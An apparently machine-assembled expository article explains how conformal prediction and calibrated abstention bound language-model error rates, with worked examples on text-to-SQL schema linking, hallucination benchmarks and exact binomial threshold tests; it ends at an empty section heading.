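# Conformal Prediction and Calibrated Abstention as Guarantees on Language-Model Error Rates, with Schema Linking as the Worked Case

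## Hallucination, abstention and schema linking

A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in the text it learned from. Its answer to a factual question can be fluent, specific and false, which researchers call a hallucination. One remedy is abstention, in which the system replies "I don't know" or asks the user for more information instead of answering. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, uses a sample of questions with known answers to set a rule for when to abstain, and gives a mathematical bound on how often the system gives wrong answers. Researchers have applied it to general question answering and to schema linking, in which a program picks out the parts of a database needed to answer a question.

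### Why models guess

Language models hallucinate partly because some facts in their training text follow no pattern that would let a model infer them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

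Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstention. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

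They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the test's instructions, along with a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right.

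Scoring rules explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside those models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, just before the first word of a reply. It measured a gap by subtracting each model's score for the likeliest opening of an abstention from its score for the likeliest opening of an answer. The gap tended to be lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, yet the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. A small separate classifier, trained on the activity of the few components behind the gap, made the choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurate. A model can therefore contain a usable signal that doesn't determine what it does,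 which is a good reason to set the rule for abstaining outside the model.

### Counting wrong answers

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The model has no search or other tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

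In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates on this test of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models do not always have lower rates. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the version of the test that Artificial Analysis (2026) used in September, then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

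The 59% rate follows the definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined. Because this calculation excludes the questions the model got right, the rate describes what the model does when it lacks the answer, and does not mean that 59% of its answers are false.

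Guarantees concern two other rates, which are just as easy to confuse. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 of them and gets 100 of those wrong. Its *overall error rate*, which the literature calls marginal risk, is the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Its *error rate among answers*, called selective risk, is 100 in 200, or 50%. Abstentions count as no error in the overall rate, so the 800 refusals keep it low even though half the answers users receive are wrong. The *answer rate*, the share of questions that get an answer, is 20%.

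Under the AA-Omniscience formula, the same system would score 100 in 900, or 11%, which matches the figure for Gemini 4 Carbon. The two have little else in common, as the table shows. The table's figures for the real models are calculated from the published scores and ignore partially correct answers.

| System | Questions answered correctly | Overall error rate | Error rate among answers | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
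|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 10% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | about 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% | 50% |

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of denominator. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% some hours later. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reconstructed the change from archived copies of the page. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. With figures this far apart, hallucination rates can't be used to compare models unless each is reported with its test and denominator.

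### Scores, thresholds and calibration questions

A system that can abstain usually attaches a *confidence score* to each answer, such as the probability the model gave to its own words or the share of repeated attempts that agree. The system answers when the score reaches a *threshold* and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold means fewer answers and, if higher-scoring answers are more often correct, a smaller proportion of wrong ones.

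The score alone doesn't determine where the threshold should be. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right; answers with that score may be correct 95% of the time on one model and 60% on another. Conformal methods therefore use a *calibration set*, a collection of questions with known answers that is kept out of training. Practitioners run the system on these questions, record each answer's score and give each answer a *correctness label* of right or wrong. The labelled scores show how many mistakes any given threshold would have let through, and a formula uses these counts to set the threshold for future questions.

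The step from past to future questions relies on an assumption called *exchangeability*. The calibration questions and the next question are exchangeable if every order in which they could have appeared was equally probable, so that the new question's position does not distinguish it from the others. Questions drawn at random from the same stream satisfy this. The assumption fails if the calibration questions came from a company's accountants in spring and the new ones come from its engineers in autumn, and the calculation does not detect the failure.

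### From a question to a database query

Relational databases hold much of the world's structured information as records in tables with named columns. The *schema* of a database is the list of its tables and columns and the links between them. To retrieve information, a user normally writes a query in SQL, a formal language that few people outside technical jobs can write. Text-to-SQL systems take a question in ordinary language and write the query.

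A wrong query is a hallucination that is especially hard to catch. It often runs without an error and returns a normal-looking result, and the people who most need the system are the least able to check it. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) argues for abstention on these grounds, and adds that users who don't know the schema will ask for things the database doesn't contain. In its test, half of the questions had no correct query. A system earned one point for a correct query or for refusing an impossible question, earned nothing for refusing an answerable one, and lost points for any wrong query. A system that refused everything would score 50%. With a ten-point penalty, the 14 systems tested on four datasets beat that score in only two of 56 cases, both narrowly. Today's systems are much stronger, but when mistakes do enough harm, a system that answers most questions well can still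 be less useful than one that refuses them all.

A small motor-racing database shows where such mistakes come from. It has three tables:

- `races`, with columns `raceId`, `year`, `round`, `circuitId` and `name`
- `drivers`, with columns `driverId`, `forename` and `surname`
- `lapTimes`, with columns `raceId`, `driverId`, `lap`, `position`, `time` and `milliseconds`

A user asks which race had the fastest first lap. One possible query is:

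```sql
SELECT races.name
FROM races JOIN lapTimes ON races.raceId = lapTimes.raceId
WHERE lapTimes.lap = 1
ORDER BY lapTimes.milliseconds
LIMIT 1;
```

The query matches each lap time to its race, keeps the first laps, sorts them from fastest to slowest and returns the name of the race at the top. Before writing the query, a system has to identify the parts of the schema that the query needs, which here are the tables `races` and `lapTimes` and their columns `name`, `raceId`, `lap` and `milliseconds`. This is called *schema linking*. Many systems do it as a separate step, where one model lists tables and columns and another writes SQL from the list.

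Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the question in a public benchmark and use it in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* to show how linking can fail. "Race" can mean the name of the race, in `races`, or its identifying number, `raceId`, which is already present in `lapTimes`. On the second reading, the query needs only one table and returns a number instead of a name. Chen and colleagues regard both readings as valid. Even with more knowledge of motor racing, a model could not tell which one the user meant, so it should ask.

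Other linking errors are plain mistakes. The *f1db user guide* (2021), which documents a Formula 1 database with a lap-time table of this design, lists `time` as text, such as "1:43.762", and `milliseconds` as a whole number. A system that links "fastest" to `time` will sort the laps as text, which can put a lap of just over ten minutes ahead of one under two minutes. If the user asks which driver earns the most, no choice of columns is right, because the database holds no salaries.

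The two main benchmarks for the task are Spider and BIRD. Spider contains 200 databases from different domains, with 8,659 questions for training and 1,034 for development, each paired with a reference query written by people. BIRD, the source of the racing question, is harder. Some of its questions come with a hint, for instance that "fastest lap" refers to the lowest value in `milliseconds`. Researchers commonly report *execution accuracy* on both benchmarks, which is the share of questions on which the system's query and the reference query give matching results when run on the database. As the racing question suggests, a system can interpret a question in a valid way and still be marked wrong because its result differs from the reference.

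Chen and colleagues tested how much schema linking matters by giving a comparatively small fine-tuned model either the entire schema or only the correct tables and columns for BIRD's development questions. Execution accuracy was 64.5% with the entire schema and 72.4% with only the correct parts, close to the 73.0% of the best published method they cite, which used a far larger model. Accurate linking evidently helps, but more than a quarter of the queries still failed when the linking was perfect, so a bound on linking errors alone does not bound the rate of wrong results.

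### What a useful guarantee would have to state

Suppose a supplier tells the owner of the racing database that its system has "a hallucination rate of at most 5%, guaranteed". If the supplier means the overall error rate, a system that never answers meets the guarantee, and so does one that answers one question in ten and gets half of those answers wrong. The model might also meet it without ever abstaining, if its *base risk*, the error rate when it answers every question, is already below 5%.

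The owner therefore needs to know which error rate the supplier is bounding, and how many questions will get an answer at that *target level*. The owner also needs to know what test defines "wrong", such as a result that differs from the reference query's or a column missed in the linking step. The threshold depends on which questions happened to land in the calibration set. Some guarantees hold only on average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn, while others hold for the particular threshold in use, except with a small *failure probability* that the supplier can specify in advance.

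A useful guarantee might be that, for questions exchangeable with the 2,000 calibration questions on this racing database, at most 5% of the queries the system returns will give a different result from the reference query, with at most a 1% chance that an unlucky calibration set has made this false. The guarantee would also include the share of questions the system answered in a separate trial, here 70%.

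## How a calibration set fixes the threshold for answering

The threshold comes from counting mistakes on the calibration set and adding a small allowance for the next question, whose answer nobody has checked. The allowance comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Their method returns a set of candidate answers instead of abstaining, but the rule for abstention uses the same idea.

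### Prediction sets and the argument from ranks

Suppose a model has to decide which column of the racing database "fastest" refers to in a question. It gives `milliseconds` a probability of 0.70, `time` 0.25 and `position` 0.05. A *prediction set* keeps every plausible column, and its *coverage* is the probability that it contains the right one. The owner wants coverage of at least 90%, so the allowed error rate, α, is 0.10.

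The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*, which keeps the data for training apart from the data for calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps:

1. Choose a *nonconformity score*, a number that is higher the worse a candidate fits the question. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave the candidate.
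2. Compute this score for the right answer to each of the *n* calibration questions.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate whose score is no higher than that.

With 199 calibration questions, the rank is 200 × 0.9 = 180. If the 180th lowest score is 0.80, the set contains every column with a probability of at least 0.20, here `milliseconds` and `time`.

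The set misses the right column only if that column's score on the new question is higher than the 180th lowest calibration score. If the questions are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions when ranked with the 199 calibration scores. The set includes the right column exactly when the new score is in one of the lowest 180 positions, so the coverage is 180/200, or 90%. For other values of *n* and α, rounding can raise coverage above 1 − α, but by less than 1/(*n* + 1). Ties can only raise coverage. If the cut-off's rank is larger than *n*, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the cut-off, and the set must include every candidate.

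This argument holds whatever the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores would give valid coverage, though the sets would then be random collections of labels, large enough to contain the right one often enough. The calibration questions do need to be kept out of training, because a model that had memorised their answers would give those answers unusually low scores, and the new question would no longer be one of 200 interchangeable questions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the exact requirement that, given the training data, the calibration questions and the new question must be exchangeable.

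### The rule for abstaining

A system that answers or abstains can become more cautious by raising its threshold, rather than by enlarging a prediction set. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to cases like this. It replaced the event of missing the right answer with a *loss*, a number that measures how bad an outcome is. The loss must have an upper limit and must never increase as the system becomes more cautious.

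For abstention, the loss on a question is 1 if the system answers wrongly, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The average loss is then the overall error rate. Write *L*(λ) for the average loss on the *n* calibration questions when the threshold is λ. The rule chooses the lowest threshold, and so the one that answers the most questions, for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *L*(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

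Since *n* × *L*(λ) is just the number of wrong answers that the threshold lets through, the condition is easier to read as

(wrong answers + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The rule adds one to the number of wrong answers, in effect counting the next question as wrong. With 199 calibration questions and a target of 10%, this total may not exceed 20, so the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong answers. An invented calibration set for the racing database shows how to choose the threshold. The confidence score in this example is how many of ten repeated attempts agree with the system's query.

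| Threshold | Questions answered, of 199 | Wrong answers | (Wrong answers + 1)/200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer everything) | 199 | 50 | 25.5% |
| 6 | 160 | 31 | 16% |
| 7 | 145 | 24 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 128 | 19 | 10% |
| 9 | 102 | 12 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 70 | 6 | 3.5% |

The rule sets the threshold at 8. The system then answers 64% of the calibration questions, and 19 of its 128 answers (15%) are wrong. This 15% is compatible with the target, which applies to the overall error rate.

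The extra 1 sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With eight questions and a target of 10%, even a threshold that let no mistakes through would give 1/9, or 11%, so the system must abstain on every question. With nine questions, it can answer if the threshold lets no mistakes through. A 5% target needs at least 19 questions and a 1% target at least 99.

A developer might instead leave out the extra 1 and choose the lowest threshold whose observed error rate meets the target. With 199 questions, the limit is still 19 mistakes. With ten questions, the limit is one mistake instead of none, and the overall error rate on new questions could average as much as 2/11, or 18%.

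*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to database queries. It draws 50 candidate queries for each question and groups those that return the same result. The confidence score is the largest group's share of the usable candidates, and the rule sets the threshold at a target of 10%.

### Why the bound holds

The proof in *Conformal Risk Control* compares the threshold chosen by the rule, λ̂, with a second threshold, λ′. The second is the lowest threshold at which at most a share α of all *n* + 1 questions end in a wrong answer. Nobody could compute λ′ in practice, because that would require knowing the right answer to the new question as well as to the *n* calibration questions.

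1. The loss on the new question is at most 1, and the rule has already allowed for a loss of 1. Any threshold that satisfies the rule therefore also keeps the average over all *n* + 1 questions at or below α. It follows that λ̂ is at least as high as λ′.
2. Raising a threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention, but never the reverse. The loss on the new question at λ̂ is therefore no greater than its loss at λ′.
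3. The value of λ′ depends on which *n* + 1 questions are in the collection, and not on their order. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any one of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average loss over the collection, which is at most α.

Together these steps show that the expected loss on the new question, at the threshold actually used, is at most α.

The proof uses monotonicity, the property that the loss never increases with the threshold, only at the second step, but it fails without it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues construct non-monotone losses for which the same rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves the original result in a way that isolates this step. The proof leaves out each question in turn and measures how much the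 average loss changes when the threshold is set from the remaining ones. If the change is small, a bound follows whether or not the loss is monotone. Monotonicity guarantees that leaving a question out does not increase the average loss. The error rate among answers is not monotone, because a higher threshold can remove right answers and keep wrong ones, so it needs other methods.

If scores are tied and the threshold can be any real number, there may be no lowest threshold that satisfies the rule. In the table, every threshold just above 7 lets through 19 mistakes, while 7 itself lets through 24. The acceptable thresholds approach 7 but exclude it, so a developer who answered at scores of 7 or more would break the bound. *Conformal Risk Control* excludes such cases with a continuity condition on the loss. Restricting the threshold to a finite list, such as the whole numbers and one value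 that means "always abstain", also solves the problem.

### How far one calibration set can miss

The 10% bound holds only on average over calibration sets. The owner of the racing database has just one calibration set, and the threshold it produces may give an overall error rate above or below 10%.

Each of the 199 calibration questions has a value, which is the confidence score of its answer if that answer is wrong and a number below every threshold if it is right. If the scores have no ties, the rule places the threshold just above the 20th highest value. A new question gets a wrong answer only if its own value is among the top 20 of all 200, which has a probability of 10%. Abstention with a right-or-wrong loss is therefore split conformal prediction in another form, so results about the spread of coverage also apply to the overall error rate.

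In split conformal prediction, coverage varies with the calibration set and follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. This is because only the ranks of the scores matter, so the scores can be treated as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the 180th lowest of 199 scores, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 180 and 20. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2)), or 2.1 percentage points, where *n* = 199 and α = 0.10.

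With a 10% target and 199 calibration questions, 90% of calibration sets would give an overall error rate between about 6.8% and 13.7%. About 47% would give a rate above the target, and about one in six a rate above 12%. These figures hold when the scores have no ties and the model makes enough mistakes for the threshold to matter; otherwise the error rates tend to be lower. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise notes that the standard coverage guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives unusually low coverage.

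A larger calibration set narrows the spread, but halving the spread takes about four times as many questions. With 1,000 questions, 90% of calibration sets would give an overall error rate between about 8.5% and 11.6%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 questions sufficient for most purposes.

The owner can also guard against an unlucky draw of the calibration set by using a stricter limit. To keep the overall error rate at or below 10% with a failure probability of at most 5%, the limit calculated from the Beta distribution is 12 wrong answers among the 199 instead of 19. In the invented example, this moves the threshold from 8 to 9 and reduces the share of questions answered from 64% to 51%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that makes less use of the fact that losses are only 0 or 1, the limit would be two wrong answers.

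This stronger guarantee on the spread requires independent questions drawn from the same distribution, while exchangeability is enough for the average, as the textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explains. Without independence, the distribution of the calibration scores may not converge to the true one as the calibration set grows.

A trial on new questions adds random variation. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that coverage measured on a finite test set follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration and test sets. With 199 calibration questions, testing on 200 new questions raises the standard deviation of measured coverage from 2.1 to 3.0 points. A single trial that measures an overall error rate of 8% or 12% is therefore weak evidence of whether the threshold is safe or something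 has gone wrong.

### Applying the rule to hallucination

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to a language model's wrong answers. Its error rates are for Gemini Pro, a 2023 Google model that is now several generations old. The procedure is still a useful example because it shows how much has to be in place before the formula can work.

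The confidence score was based on how well repeated answers to the same question agreed. For each question, the model generated one main answer, choosing the most likely word at each step, and then ten more with some randomness in the choice of words. The system treated the main answer as reliable if the other ten agreed with it. Because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, the researchers used the model itself to judge agreement. In one version, the model rated each extra answer from 0 to 10 for similarity to the main one. The *match count* is the number of answers rated above a cut-off.

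A version that required less computation showed the model all ten extra answers in one prompt and asked how many meant the same as the main answer. The *expected match count* is the average of the possible replies, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. It can take fractional values, which allows a finer choice of threshold, but calculating it requires access to the model's internal probabilities. As a baseline, the researchers used the log-probability of the main answer, which measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording.

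All the similarity prompts included the question, because two answers with different meanings can both be right. For example, "Paris" and "London" are both correct if the request is to name a European capital. No method of this kind can detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

#### Deciding whether an answer matches the reference

Calibration also needs a correctness label for every answer, and checking thousands by hand is expensive. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore built an automatic *match test*, which compares the main answer with the reference answer and marks the main answer correct if their similarity reaches a second threshold. They set this threshold separately, using 100 hand-checked question-answer pairs for each of two datasets.

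For TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers, the researchers measured the share of words in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. With a threshold of one half, this test matched the human check on all 100 pairs.

Temporal Sequences was harder. A typical question lists when various people saw Jennifer and asks when she could have gone to the library. The reference answer is "1pm to 4pm", but the model might write a paragraph that mentions every time in the question. Counting shared words produced 13 errors in 100, and a related measure that also penalises extra words produced 45. The researchers switched to the model's own similarity rating, and a threshold of 7 reduced the errors to 4.

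The conformal rule then bounds how often the match test accepts a wrong answer as right. These errors matter because they make the measured error rate too low. A stricter match threshold never increases their number, so the loss is monotone and the rule applies. Temporal Sequences had four such errors in 100, which gives a bound of (4 + 1)/101, or about 5%, and TriviaQA had none, which gives about 1%. On average, the true error rate therefore exceeds the measured rate by at most five percentage points on Temporal Sequences and one on TriviaQA.

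These allowances are added to the target, so a system calibrated to 5% on Temporal Sequences has a bound of about 10% on answers that a human checker would call wrong. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) later proposed choosing the two thresholds together from a single calibration set.

#### Results

The researchers used 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences and 1,000 from TriviaQA, and held back a fifth of each for testing. They repeated the calibration ten times at each of several sample sizes, starting from ten questions.

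At a 5% target, the formula requires at least 19 calibration questions, so the system abstained from every question when it had only 10 or 15. With 20, using the expected match count, it answered 64% of the Temporal Sequences questions with an overall error rate of 5.4%, which is within the noise of the target. Without the extra 1 in the formula, the system never had to abstain from every question, but its error rate with 10 calibration questions was 7.9%.

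They also tested three methods whose guarantees are meant to hold with 95% probability, and reported that two performed almost as well as the conformal rule. The small-sample figures for one of the two, based on relative entropy, can't have come from the formula in the paper. With ten calibration questions and no mistakes, that formula gives an upper bound of 34% on the error rate, so a system with a 10% target should always abstain. The published table shows it abstaining on 0.4% of the Temporal Sequences questions, with an overall error rate of 12.3%. The comparison is therefore not a reliable measure of how much performance is lost by requiring a high-probability guarantee.

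The next table gives the conformal rule's results with the largest calibration sets, which have 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is calculated from the published averages, and all error rates are measured with the automatic match test.

| Dataset and target | Confidence score | Overall error rate | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
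| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 89% | 7% |
| | Expected match count | 8.2% | 88% | 9% |
| | Log-probability | 8.4% | 78% | 11% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 60% | 3% |
| | Expected match count | 3.5% | 67% | 5% |
| | Log-probability | 3.8% | 39% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 86% | 16% |
| | Expected match count | 14.2% | 89% | 16% |
| | Log-probability | 14.3% | 63% | 23% |
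| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | none given |
| | Expected match count | 7.1% | 35% | 20% |
| | Log-probability | 6.2% | 46% | 14% |

Every overall error rate is below its target, some by more than the theory predicts. At the 20% target on TriviaQA, with the expected match count, the left-hand side of the rule was 19.7% on the calibration questions, but the error rate on the test questions was 14.2%. The most likely reason is that the 200 test questions happened to be easier. The error rate on a sample of that size has a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points, and the ten repetitions appear to have redrawn only the calibration questions. The results are consistent with the guarantee but too imprecise to show how closely the error rate follows the target.

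On Temporal Sequences, the agreement-based scores worked as intended. The model got about 12% of the questions wrong when it answered nearly all of them. With the match count as the score and a 5% target, the error rate among answers fell to about 3%, and the model still answered 60% of the questions. With log-probability as the score, the model had to abstain far more often for a similar overall error rate, as the researchers expected for long answers.

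On TriviaQA, by contrast, lowering the target from 20% to 10% made the match count abstain on every question. The published averages imply that all ten extra answers agreed with the main one on about four questions in five, and that the wrong answers among these came to about 12% of all questions. Even the strictest threshold that allowed any answers therefore gave an error rate above the target. The expected match count met the target by answering only 35% of questions. A fifth of those answers were wrong, about the same proportion as when the model answered almost everything, so the overall error rate fell because the model answered fewer questions.

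## Bounding the error rate among the answers given

Users judge a question-answering system by the answers they receive, so Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue for bounding the error rate among those answers. A user can always see whether the system answered, but needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. In the racing example, a threshold that met a 10% target for the overall error rate still left 15% of the answers wrong.

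### Why the overall rule does not carry over

The error rate among answers is the overall error rate divided by the answer rate. Raising the confidence threshold can lower both the number of wrong answers and the total number of answers, so the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and is most confident about a few popular misconceptions. A higher threshold might remove 40 right answers and no wrong ones. The overall error rate stays the same, but the error rate among answers rises from 10% to 17%. Gemini Pro's results on TriviaQA showed a milder version of this pattern.

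The error rate among the answers given can rise with the threshold, so the proof of conformal risk control does not apply to it. There is also no safe default, because this error rate is undefined for a system that always abstains. For some models and target error rates, no threshold that allows answers meets the target, and a sound method has to be able to report that.

### An upper bound at one threshold

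Suppose a single threshold is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. If the calibration questions are drawn independently from the same source as future questions, the ones the system answers are a random sample of all the questions it would answer at that threshold. If 6 of 200 such answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher.

An *upper confidence bound* is a number calculated from the sample that is at least as high as the true rate, except with a failure probability δ, here 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one:

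6/200 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2 × 200)) = 3% + 7.6% = 10.6%.

The *exact binomial bound*, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate *b* at which the chance of getting 6 or fewer wrong answers in 200 is exactly δ. It solves

Σ (from *j* = 0 to 6) C(200, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(200 − *j*) = 0.10,

where C(200, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* questions from 200. The solution is about 5.2%. With a target of 10%, the exact bound certifies the threshold and Hoeffding's does not.

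A *p-value* expresses the same comparison as a probability. It is an upper bound on the chance of a result at least this good if the true error rate were at or above the target, and the threshold passes if the p-value is no greater than δ. The Hoeffding formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give, exp(−2*n*(α − *r*)²) for an observed rate *r* below the target, comes to 14% here, while the exact binomial p-value is 0.015%. Hoeffding's inequality is so much weaker because its margin depends only on the number of answers, whereas the exact bound reflects that the number of mistakes varies much less from sample to sample when mistakes are rare than when half the answers are wrong.

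If the sample contains no mistakes, the equation for the exact bound reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = δ. Certifying a 1% target then requires 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.10, which takes 230 answered questions. A single mistake raises the requirement to 388. With Hoeffding's bound, it would take 11,513 answers without a mistake. These counts include only answered questions, so a system that answers a quarter of what it receives needs about 920 calibration questions to produce 230 answers.

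The choice of bound can decide whether a system answers at all. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) calibrated seven small language models on TriviaQA with Hoeffding's bound and with the exact bound, over 100 random splits. At a 5% error target, Hoeffding's bound gave no acceptable threshold on any split for six of the seven models, while the exact bound gave one on every split for four of them. With the exact bound, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62% of questions and got 4% of those wrong.

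### Choosing among many thresholds

Practitioners want the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions, so they try many, and each attempt is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. For example, a useless confidence score might have a true error rate just over 10% at every threshold, with three of the thresholds letting through 22, 38 and 52 calibration answers. At δ = 0.10, the exact bound certifies a 10% target at these thresholds with at most 0, 1 and 2 mistakes respectively. Each threshold has slightly less than a 10% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 17%. Trying more thresholds raises that chance.

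The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for testing many thresholds by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.10, each must pass its test at level 0.0001. The correction is valid but stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds let through nearly the same answers and so tend to pass or fail together.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of tests with a binary search. Their algorithm sorts the calibration examples by confidence, tests the middle threshold, and continues in the more lenient or stricter half depending on the result. With 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps, and each step uses the exact binomial bound with δ/13. They applied it to image classifiers with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a classifier with a 1% error target answered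 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. The proof has a gap because it treats the threshold at each step as fixed in advance, although the search picks it using earlier results. A strict correction would have to cover every threshold the search could reach.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the search for a threshold as a problem in multiple hypothesis testing. Each threshold has its own hypothesis, that its error rate exceeds the target, and rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold. One of their procedures, *fixed-sequence testing*, needs no division of δ:

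1. List the thresholds in an order chosen without looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to most lenient.
2. Calculate the upper bound at the first threshold, using the whole of δ.
3. If the bound is at or below the target, certify the threshold and move to the next. At the first failure, stop.
4. Use the most lenient certified threshold. If there is none, abstain on every question.

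The procedure stops at any failure, so it can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the list. A valid test does that with probability at most δ, and later thresholds cannot add to the risk. In the example with the useless score, the procedure goes past the 22-answer threshold only if all 22 answers are right, so its chance of certifying an unsafe threshold is 9.8% instead of 17%. The guarantee holds even if the error rate does not fall as the threshold rises. It also holds if the thresholds are tested in a poor order, although the system then answers fewer questions.

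The calibration set for the racing database illustrates the procedure, with a 20% target for the error rate among answers and δ = 0.10.

| Threshold | Answers | Wrong | Observed error rate | Exact upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 6 | 8.6% | 14.6% | Certify |
| 9 | 102 | 12 | 11.8% | 16.9% | Certify |
| 8 | 128 | 19 | 14.8% | 19.7% | Certify |
| 7 | 145 | 24 | 16.6% | 21.2% | Stop |
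| 6 | 160 | 31 | 19.4% | | Not tested |
| 0 | 199 | 50 | 25.1% | | Not tested |

The owner can use a threshold of 8, at which the system answers 64% of the calibration questions. With a Bonferroni correction for six thresholds, only the strictest would pass, and the system would answer 35%. If the owner wanted at most 10% of answers to be wrong, the first test would fail, because six mistakes in 70 answers (8.6%) are not enough evidence that the true error rate is within that limit.

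Stopping at the first failure can end the search before it reaches a safe threshold. The strictest thresholds let through few answers, so their bounds are wide, and a handful of confident mistakes can make one fail. In an experiment on the ImageNet photographs, with 5,000 calibration images and a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that let through fewer than 25 answers. At δ = 0.10, 25 right answers out of 25 give an upper bound of 8.8%, which is below the target, so a threshold that lets through 25 answers can pass. They also describe a version that starts from several points in the list and divides δ by the number of starting points, which is useful if nobody knows in advance where the safe thresholds are.

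### Recent methods for language models

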